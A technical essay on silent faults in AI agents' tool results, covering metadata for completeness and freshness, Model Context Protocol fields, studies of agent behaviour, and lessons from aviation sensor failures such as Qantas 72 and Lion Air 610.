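Agents could skip many of these extra checks if the tool's first response contained the facts they need to judge it. A reporting tool can often look up when its data was last updated and how many records matched, and including both takes less work than a second query.

### Facts that a model cannot work out

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), a design proposal for databases that agents use, gives the example of a fraud investigator who asks how many accounts were reachable from a particular account during March. The query finds 343, but the tool returns only the first 100. If the response includes the total, the agent can report it. If it doesn't, the agent may suspect a limit because 100 is a round number, but even a more capable model couldn't work out the total from the response.

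The same applies to the age of a value and the version of the data that the query read. Only the system that ran the query had access to these facts, and rerunning the query may not recover them because the data may have changed. Zhang therefore argues that the data system should record such facts when it produces a result, since software that later receives the result can pass them on or act on them but can't reconstruct them.

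### A poor response and a better one

Suppose an agent wants to know how much a customer owes. On the afternoon of 1 December, it asks a billing tool for the customer's unpaid invoices and receives this:

```
{"status": "ok",
 "invoices": [
  {"id": 4471, "amount": 1999, "due": "2026-11-30"},
  {"id": 4502, "amount": 8450, "due": "2026-12-04"}]}
```

The agent could easily add the two amounts and report a debt of $10,449. A better response from the same tool would be:

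```
{"lookup": "found",
 "filters_applied": {"customer": "cust_88", "paid": false},
 "total_matches": 37,
 "returned": 2,
 "sorted_by": "due date, earliest first",
 "next_cursor": "c_9f2",
 "data_as_of": "2026-12-01T06:00:00Z",
 "source": "nightly copy of the billing ledger",
 "invoices": [
  {"invoice_id": "inv_4471", "amount_eur_cents": 1999,
   "due": "2026-11-30"},
  {"invoice_id": "inv_4502", "amount_eur_cents": 8450,
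   "due": "2026-12-04"}]}
```

The agent can now see that these two invoices total €104.49 and that there are 35 more. It can request the next page with the cursor `c_9f2`. It can also see that an invoice paid since six that morning would still appear as unpaid, and that the live ledger shows the current status.

The tool has to fill in `filters_applied` from the filters the database actually used. If it copied them from the agent's request, the field would hide the fact that a filter had been ignored.

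The `lookup` field separates two kinds of empty result:

```
{"lookup": "none_found", "total_matches": 0,
 "data_as_of": "2026-12-01T06:00:00Z"}

{"lookup": "could_not_look", "total_matches": null,
 "reason": "no permission to read invoices for cust_88"}
```

The tool should also mark the second response as an error, because agents notice signalled faults much more often than silent ones. A third value, such as `partly_searched`, could cover a search in which one of several databases did not respond. A service that must not reveal whether a record exists can still return "not found or not permitted", which leaves open the possibility that it does.

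The total also lets the agent put an upper limit on a count. In Zhang's method, a claim about a partial result is safe only if it would hold for every full result consistent with the response. If n records match, the tool returns r of them, and k of those meet some further condition, then

k ≤ true count ≤ k + (n − r)

One of the two returned invoices is for more than €50, so between 1 and 36 of the 37 are. Without the total count, there would be no upper limit. The list starts with the earliest due date, so the agent can safely report that no unpaid invoice was due before 30 November, but it can say only that the largest invoice is for at least €84.50. To calculate the customer's total debt, it would need the other 35 invoices, so the tool would be more useful if it also returned the sum.

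### What existing standards offer

The current Model Context Protocol specification, released on 28 July 2026, has fields for some of the information a tool could give about the freshness, completeness and origin of its output. So do the 2022 specifications of HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a vocabulary for recording where data came from.

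| Standard and field | What it provides | What it leaves out or makes optional |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol: `isError` | Marks a failed call | The tool has to notice the failure |
| Model Context Protocol: `outputSchema` | Describes the structure of a tool's results | Optional for the tool, and clients need not check results against it |
| Model Context Protocol: `nextCursor` | Leads to the next page of a list | Does not cover tool results and gives no total |
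| Model Context Protocol: `ttlMs` | How long a client may treat a result as fresh | Does not cover tool results |
| Model Context Protocol: `lastModified` | When the content last changed | Optional |
| HTTP: `Age` | Seconds since the original server produced or confirmed the response | Does not count the age of the data behind the response |
| HTTP: `ETag` and `Last-Modified` | A label for the current version and the date of its last change | Recommended but not required |
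| W3C PROV | Terms for sources, the processes that used them and the people responsible | Does not require a service to publish anything |

The Model Context Protocol's pagination doesn't help with the 37 invoices, because its cursors apply to lists of what a server offers, such as tools and prompts (*Pagination*, 2026). A billing tool has to define its own cursor and total. The specification also recommends that clients treat a missing cursor as the end of the list, so a list that stops early without a cursor looks complete.

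In July, Model Context Protocol added `resultType`, a field that every result must include. Its value for an ordinary result is "complete", which developers could easily misread. It means only that the call needs no further input, so a tool that found 4,772 documents and returned 20 would still send `"resultType": "complete"`.

The freshness field has a limited meaning too. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines a result as fresh while

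now < time received + ttlMs

The client counts `ttlMs` from when it receives the result, however old the data is. If a server reads a file from a week-old copy and sets `ttlMs` to five minutes, the client will treat the file as fresh for five minutes. The specification calls the field a hint, not a guarantee. It also allows a client to use an expired copy when it can't fetch a new one. Unless the client passes on the fetch error, this would turn a signalled fault into a silent one.

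HTTP's `Age` field can also fail to show that data is old, because a page counts as new when a server has just built it, even from an old index. HTTP fields reach the model only if the program that made the request copies them into the payload.

The date of the last change also doesn't show whether a value is current. Model Context Protocol (2025) defines `lastModified` as the time a resource was last modified. A price can stay correct for years after its last change or go out of date within a day. An agent needs to know when the source last confirmed the value, which is why the invoice example uses `data_as_of`.

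An output schema can require fields for freshness, completeness and origin, and a server that declares a schema must follow it. But schemas often leave the meaning of a value to a written description. The weather example in the Model Context Protocol specification requires `temperature` to be a number but gives the unit only in the description, "Temperature in celsius", so a validator does not check the unit.

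Many tools don't use even the fields that exist. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of 22 popular servers (programs that offer tools through the protocol), found that only three sent structured data. The survey predates the protocol's current version. Eighteen servers sent text alone, and ten of those had turned the data into prose or a similar format. One of the ten, a server for the search engine Tavily, receives relevance scores with its results but passes on only titles, addresses and text. The remaining server's developers had written output schemas, but its own library removed them before they reached the client. The servers were chosen to illustrate different approaches, so these proportions may not hold for servers in general.

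### Whether agents use the information

Including advice about what to do next in a truncation notice seems to help. In the runs that Kumar and Pandey examined, 468 notices included advice, such as how to search for particular lines, and 50 included only a statement that the software had cut the output. Agents narrowed their request after 76.9 percent of the notices with advice and 44.0 percent of those without. Only one agent stopped work immediately after a notice with advice, and none repeated the same command.

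The two kinds of notice came from existing software rather than an experiment, so they may have appeared in different situations. The 44.0 percent figure is 22 of only 50 cases, and the count doesn't show whether the agents found the missing text. It covers two open-weight models, and stronger models may need less advice.

Labels that describe a result's reliability had a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues added labels to plausible but wrong search results and told six models to consider them. The models adopted the wrong answer 75.4 percent of the time with no label or instruction, 74.9 percent with the label "High" and 70.3 percent with "Low". All six adopted fewer wrong answers with "Low" than with "High". Numerical scores had less effect, with adoption at 73.7 percent for a score of 0.95 and 71.5 percent for 0.10.

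The models hardly distinguished between named sources, adopting 72.4 percent of wrong answers labelled as from Wikipedia and 71.1 percent of those labelled as from the social network X. Average adoption fell slightly even with favourable labels, so the instruction to consider labels may explain part of the effect. Labels might matter more when an agent can choose between conflicting results, which it couldn't do in this test. The test labelled only wrong results, so it can't show how many correct results agents would reject because of a "Low" label.

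Showing a tool result's age may help agents avoid acting wrongly on very old data. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent received a genuine but very old tool result. The agent took a wrong action in all ten trials when it couldn't see the result's age, and in six of ten when it could. If showing the age made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 9 percent of the time.

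These effects are much smaller than those of the clearer wording Jeffries tested, which gave the missing fact directly and often included instructions on what not to conclude. An agent that receives a score of 0.10 or an age in seconds has to work out what it implies. A tool could instead return "This copy is nine days old. Check the live ledger before you quote a balance."

### When the metadata is wrong or expensive

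Metadata can be wrong. The historical archive's search tool falsely reported that it had "Searched the FULL text", which did more harm than reporting nothing would have, because it gave agents a reason to rule out a missed match. Similarly, if a wrapper sets `data_as_of` to the time of the call, week-old data will appear current. Zhang points out that a check on an agent's claims is only as reliable as the programs that describe the results.

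Sometimes a tool cannot detect what it has missed. Many search tools match queries to passages by meaning, using an approximate index that skips most of the collection to save time. They rarely report their recall, the share of relevant passages they found. Zhang notes that newer methods can guarantee a level of recall for each query, but the guarantee doesn't cover relevant documents that were never added to the index. A search tool can still state which collection it searched and when its index was built, and avoid presenting the number of results it returned as the total number of matches.

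Exact totals can also take a lot of computation, because the database may have to go through every matching record to count them. In the worst case, according to Zhang, producing the evidence for a result takes as much computation as the query itself. A tool can reduce this work by stopping the count at a limit and reporting, for example, "at least 1,000".

Metadata takes up space in the agent's context too. In the runs that Kumar and Pandey studied, the median tool result was between 118 and 286 tokens long, depending on the model and agent framework. Sixty tokens of metadata would make such a result between a fifth and a half longer, and the harness would send those tokens to the model again at every later step. But the number of steps explained 84 percent of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 4 percent for the average size of a result. This is partly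 because every step automatically adds to the cost, but metadata that saves the agent a few unnecessary searches could still easily lower the total. The harness can also leave out fields that don't matter, such as the cursor when the agent already has every record.

### Checks at the boundary

Because agents often ignore what they read, Zhang recommends that developers "enforce" conditions instead of merely informing the agent about them. The place to do this is the boundary where a result enters the agent's context. For the billing tool, the harness could apply these rules:

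- If `lookup` is `could_not_look`, report an error.
- If `returned` is less than `total_matches` and there is no cursor, report that the rest is unavailable.
- If `data_as_of` is older than the task allows, fetch the live record or report an error.
- If an amount is not in the expected currency, convert it or reject it.

Each rule turns a silent fault into a signalled one, but none would work on the original response, which lacked the fields they test. An output schema can express some of these rules. Since July, the Model Context Protocol has allowed schemas to use the full JSON Schema language, so a schema could require `total_matches` to be null whenever the tool could not search. But JSON Schema cannot compare two numbers in the same response, so the second rule needs ordinary code.

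Harnesses also shorten long results at this boundary, and careless cutting can make accurate metadata false. If the harness cut the invoice response after a fixed number of characters, the agent might receive one invoice with metadata that still gave `"returned": 2`. The harness should remove whole invoices, correct the count, and give the agent a way to request the removed ones. Tools should also put the metadata before the records, since crude truncation usually removes the end.

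Zhang proposes a further check on the agent's answer. The agent would write each factual claim in a fixed form that cites a tool result, and software would test the claim against that result's metadata before the user saw it. The claim "the customer has two unpaid invoices" would fail because the metadata gives a total of 37. The software would label any sentence it could not test as "unchecked". Zhang reports no trial of the full design. The check would also leave some questions unanswered, so Zhang recommends measuring how many requests get an answer as well as how many answers contain unsupported claims. A system that labelled every sentence "unchecked" would score perfectly on both measures without verifying anything.

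Metadata remains useful after the task ends, because people and agents reuse saved answers. Suppose a correction to the March records adds a 344th account to the fraud investigator's data. The saved answer of 343 is now wrong, but none of the accounts stored with it has changed, so comparing the correction with those accounts would not reveal the error. Zhang recommends recording everything an answer depended on and marking the answer "possibly stale" when any of it changes. If the recorded dependencies are too broad, the system will recalculate some answers that were still correct.

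### Auditing existing tools

Developers can look for missing information in tools they already run. Jeffries wrote a short prompt that instructs a coding agent to find every place where a program turns a tool's internal result into text for a model. The agent compares this text with what the code actually did, using logged results if they exist and constructed examples otherwise. It looks for unstated search limits, lists cut short, estimates that look like recorded facts, and identifiers that a reader could confuse with others. For each problem, it cites the line of code, quotes the text and explains what a model would wrongly conclude. The agent must not change anything.

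Jeffries ran the prompt with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on an old version of the historical archive's software. Both found the two known defects that were still present, and neither reported the two that developers had already fixed. Together they also found 12 new defects. In one of these, a search tool retrieved five results but returned only three, without mentioning the others.

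The same prompt revealed that the OpenClaw tool `attachments_fetch` was limited to recent messages and that Hermes cut lines without marking the cuts. The OpenClaw limit could lead an agent to tell a user that an existing message did not exist. No decision had been made on the Hermes fix when the paper came out.

The archive results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Jeffries already knew the archive's defects when he wrote the prompt. Other language models, told to try to refute each finding, confirmed the 12 new defects, but a person reviewed only some of them. Nobody has measured how many defects the prompt misses. The prompt also works only where the developer has the source code, so it can show that a wrapper discards a total but not that a remote service never sent one.

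## Automated control systems that trusted faulty sensors

Aircraft engineers faced silent faults long before AI agents existed. Like an AI agent, an automatic throttle or a flight control computer relies only on the values it receives, and a sensor can return a wrong value marked as good. Investigators have traced several of these faults from the first wrong number to the last action, as they did with the Mars Climate Orbiter.

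### Turkish Airlines 1951: a height of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a radio altimeter, which measures height by timing a radio signal reflected from the ground.

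The aircraft had two of these altimeters. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left one and switched to the right one only if the left one reported a fault. During the approach the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and labelled this value "normal", so the autothrottle did not switch.

The wrong value did not affect the engines at first. The autothrottle has a mode that cuts power to idle just before touchdown. It enters this mode only when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are far enough out, and the aircraft is not holding an altitude. At 2,000 feet the crew selected a descent, which met the last condition, and the autothrottle cut the power.

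The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right-hand altimeter, which gave correct readings. It kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose, and the speed fell from the planned 144 knots to about 107.

The crew had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. False landing-gear warnings had sounded several times, and the captain and another pilot had both mentioned the radio altimeter. But their manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left radio altimeter. Their displays showed the autothrottle's new mode, "RETARD", but low power seemed normal because the aircraft had to lose speed and height to reach the landing path from above. The crew were still working through the landing checklist and missed the falling speed.

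At 460 feet the control columns shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back. The crew applied full power nine seconds after the warning, but by then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover.

Data recorded on 1,143 earlier flights by this aircraft showed 148 wrong radio heights, most of which pilots had not reported. In 2004 Boeing had reviewed two cases in which the autothrottle entered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided that the cases posed no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene.

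### Lion Air 610: one sensor and repeated commands

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). The plane had a wrong reading for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A high angle can lead to a stall, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high.

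MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. When the pilots raised the nose, MCAS could push it down again because the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. It had also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

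The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS did not compare them. The flight recorder showed differences in speed and altitude between the left and right instruments, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account. The pilots could tell from these differences that some data was wrong, but not that software was using it to move the nose. *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation, describes MCAS as "undisclosed".

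Mechanics had installed the faulty sensor before the previous flight. The crew of that flight had similar problems, but their report was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault.

### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

The Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas 72 on 7 October 2008 carried three units that supplied angle of attack and other flight data, and its computers compared them to guard against faulty data. Even so, the aircraft pitched down twice while cruising at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explains how this happened in its report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011).

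One unit began to send brief wrong values, or spikes, marked as valid. Many probably arose when the unit labeled the value of one quantity as another, much as agents confused document numbers with scan numbers. The flight control computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and used sensor 3 to check them. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of the three, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the discrepancy lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

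This filter removed almost every spike, but it had a gap:

1. A first spike from sensor 1 started the 1.2-second hold.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. When the hold ended, the computers accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with sensor 3.
4. A second spike was present at that moment.

In the manufacturer's simulation of the first pitch-down, sensor 1 read 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 read 2.3. Their average is about 26 degrees, which would mean a stall was near. The computers moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that control pitch) 10 degrees to push the nose down. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

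The other two units were correct throughout, and the faulty one had marked some of its other data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid. The computers had no rule for using this evidence when the hold ended. In the two minutes between the first spikes and the first pitch-down, the pilots received a stream of warnings. None included an instruction to switch off the faulty air data, and the pilots had no reason to suspect that it could affect the flight controls.

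### Voting among three sensors

With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take the majority or the median. Suppose each sensor is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if at least two are wrong:

P(exactly two wrong) = 3p²(1 − p)

P(all three wrong) = p³

P(vote can fail) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

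If p = 0.01, the result is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so voting makes a wrong result about 34 times less likely than using one sensor. The probability may be lower still for a median, because if one wrong sensor reads too high and the other too low, the median is still the correct reading. If p is above 0.5, however, voting makes a wrong result more likely.

The formula holds only if the sensors' errors are independent. If a common cause made two sensors wrong at once in one reading in 1,000, that rate alone would be more than three times the 0.0003 calculated above.

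The A330's designers knew that sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong and outvote a correct sensor 1. The two were close together on the right side of the aircraft, so sideways airflow could make both wrong in the same way. The manufacturer saw this happen on a test flight in December 1991. The redesign that followed introduced the 1.2-second hold, which created the gap that caused the Qantas accident. The ATSB found that the safety analysis had identified the risk of a false nose-down command, but only if two units failed at once.

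Simply comparing two sensors' readings might have prevented the Turkish Airlines accident. From 2006, new Boeing 737s had autothrottle software that blocked the landing mode if the two radio height readings differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this software. However, the Dutch Safety Board found that the comparison did not always stop the autothrottle from wrongly entering landing mode.

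### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A computer can also test a single sensor against a model of what it should read. The difference is called a residual:

residual = reading − prediction

The computer rejects a reading if the absolute value of its residual exceeds a threshold. Suppose an aircraft is at 2,000 feet over flat ground and descending at 1,400 feet a minute, or 23.3 feet a second. Its vertical speed comes from a separate instrument, and the threshold is 50 feet.

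| Time | Predicted height | Reading | Residual | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,977 ft | 1,970 ft | −7 ft | Accept |
| 2 seconds | 1,953 ft | 1,959 ft | +6 ft | Accept |
| 3 seconds | 1,930 ft | −8 ft | −1,938 ft | Reject |

A reading of −8 feet is close to what an altimeter shows on the ground, so a simple range check might accept it. The residual test rejects it because no airliner can descend 1,900 feet in a second.

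Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off as a sanity check. If normal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 feet, a threshold of 30 feet would reject 0.27 percent of good readings. At one reading a second, that is about ten false alarms an hour. A threshold of 50 feet would cause a false alarm only about every 20 days, but would miss more small faults.

Slow drift is harder to catch. If the computer bases each prediction on the previous reading, a sensor that drifts by 10 feet a second will always produce a residual of about 10 feet and never fail the test. If the computer instead predicts from the original 2,000 feet, it will catch the drift after about five seconds, but small errors in the vertical speed will also build up and eventually cause false alarms. The model also has to be accurate, since hills would change the radio height even in level flight.

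A residual test could have caught the Qantas spikes as well. In level flight, the angle of attack is close to the aircraft's pitch, so a reading of 50.6 degrees with the nose only slightly raised makes no sense. The ATSB lists this kind of comparison among the features that could have prevented the accident or reduced its effects. The test would have needed pitch data from another unit, because the faulty one was sending wrong pitch data too.

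### Validity flags and limits on authority

Many sensors send a validity flag with each reading. The Boeing's radio altimeter used three flags. "Normal" meant the altimeter had found no fault, "fail warn" meant it had found one, and "non computed data" meant the returning signal was too weak to use. Systems that received the readings were supposed to ignore any with either of the last two flags.

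A flag helps only if the device can detect its own fault. The altimeter marked its −8 feet reading as "normal", and its computer passed its self-test even after the crash. On Qantas 72, the faulty unit's range checks ran before the corruption occurred, and most of the spikes were within the permitted range anyway. A success status from an agent's tool has the same weakness.

A system that receives a flag must also stop using the flagged data. In tests after the Turkish Airlines crash, a different model of autothrottle entered landing mode based on height readings flagged "non computed data", although it was designed not to. Similarly, the financial agents in *AgentDrift* kept using data that a cross-check had flagged.

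Limiting what an automated system can do reduces the harm when a wrong value passes every check. On the A330, one protection could move the elevators by about 4 degrees and another by 6, and together they produced the 10-degree movement. One could not operate in the landing configuration, and below 500 feet the other activated only if a high reading lasted two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet in the first pitch-down, and the ATSB considered it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed the aircraft.

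A limit on an automated system's actions has to cover the total effect of repeated actions. Software that can lower an aircraft's nose by only one degree at a time can still lower it by ten degrees if it acts ten times. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing changed MCAS so that it would operate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed and activate only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would also always be able to override it with the control column. For an agent that issues refunds, a limit of €50 per refund would need a limit on the daily total as well.

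### Air France 447: a detected fault and a failed handover

When a control system can't rely on its sensors, it can switch to a simpler mode and hand control to a person. An Air France A330 did this on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board died.

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, so a single cause affected several sources at once. The computers detected that the readings had become inconsistent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the data as designed, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections.

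The sudden change startled the two copilots, who were alone in the cockpit because the captain had just left. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Their control inputs took the aircraft outside its safe limits in less than a minute. It hit the sea about four and a half minutes after leaving its cruising altitude.

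The computers detected the wrong airspeed and stopped using it in the automatic controls, but this did not give the pilots a plan. The pilots had to take over the hardest part of the flight with little time to work out what had happened.

Pilots can take over successfully when they know what to do. The fault behind the Qantas 72 accident occurred on three known flights. In 2006, a crew switched off the faulty air data after 30 minutes. When the fault occurred on Qantas 72, no procedure existed for handling it. In December 2008, another crew had new instructions from the manufacturer and switched off the faulty air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

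A person who takes over from an agent also needs to know which result failed, what the agent has already changed and what to do next. A message such as "Tool error, please review" would leave them to work all this out, perhaps with a payment half complete.

### Why people miss silent faults

The Turkish Airlines crew saw the wrong height reading but missed its effect on the engines. Sidney Dekker, who studied the crew's actions for the investigation, calls the accident an "automation surprise" in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009).

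Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people use automation defines misuse as relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. How well people monitor automation depends partly on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how noticeable its indicators are. The Turkish Airlines crew were busy, and the main sign of the wrong mode was one word on a display. The Dutch Safety Board recommended assessing an audible low-speed warning, which could alert pilots who had not noticed that their speed was too low.

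*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, examined two kinds of mistake in professional pilots. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation has not pointed it out. In a commission error, a person follows an automated cue that is wrong. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared.

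*Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a related experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Students who had only the ordinary instruments responded at a much higher rate than those with the aid.

Agents, like pilots, tend to miss faults that come without a warning, but perhaps for different reasons. A pilot may stop checking a system after years without a fault. An agent usually begins a conversation with no record of how its tools have performed, so its readiness to accept their output must come from its training or instructions.

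### How far the comparison with agents holds

The accidents most closely resemble agent failures in how the wrong value entered the system. MCAS acted on a single sensor, just as many agents rely on a single database or search tool. In the Turkish Airlines and Qantas accidents, the wrong value was marked as good, and the automatic system responded to it as designed. All three aircraft had correct evidence on board, but the part of the system that acted did not use it at the right moment.

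The remedies transfer less easily to agents, because aircraft designers have knowledge that agent developers usually lack. Physics limits how fast an aircraft can descend, so a computer can reject an impossible change in altitude, but no such law predicts how many invoices a customer has left unpaid. Some tool results do obey exact rules, such as counts that must add up to a total, and a harness can check those much as a residual test does.

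An aircraft also has a fixed set of sensors that engineers can study for years before it carries passengers, whereas an agent may use a web service that its developer has never tested and that changes the following week. Three search tools may look like independent sensors but draw on the same web page, so the voting formula would give false confidence.

Aviation rules also tie the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. For a "hazardous" failure, the guidance that applied to the A330 set a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The ATSB knew of one such pitch-down in 28 million hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within that range. Developers rarely have a comparable figure for a tool's silent faults, so they can't put a reliable value of p into the formula. Even in aviation, the analysis covered only failures that engineers had thought of, which did not include the repeated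 spikes.

Most agent tasks can wait, which gives agents one advantage over control systems. A flight control computer has to keep flying the aircraft even without reliable data, but an agent that can't confirm a supplier's account number can usually hold the payment and ask someone.
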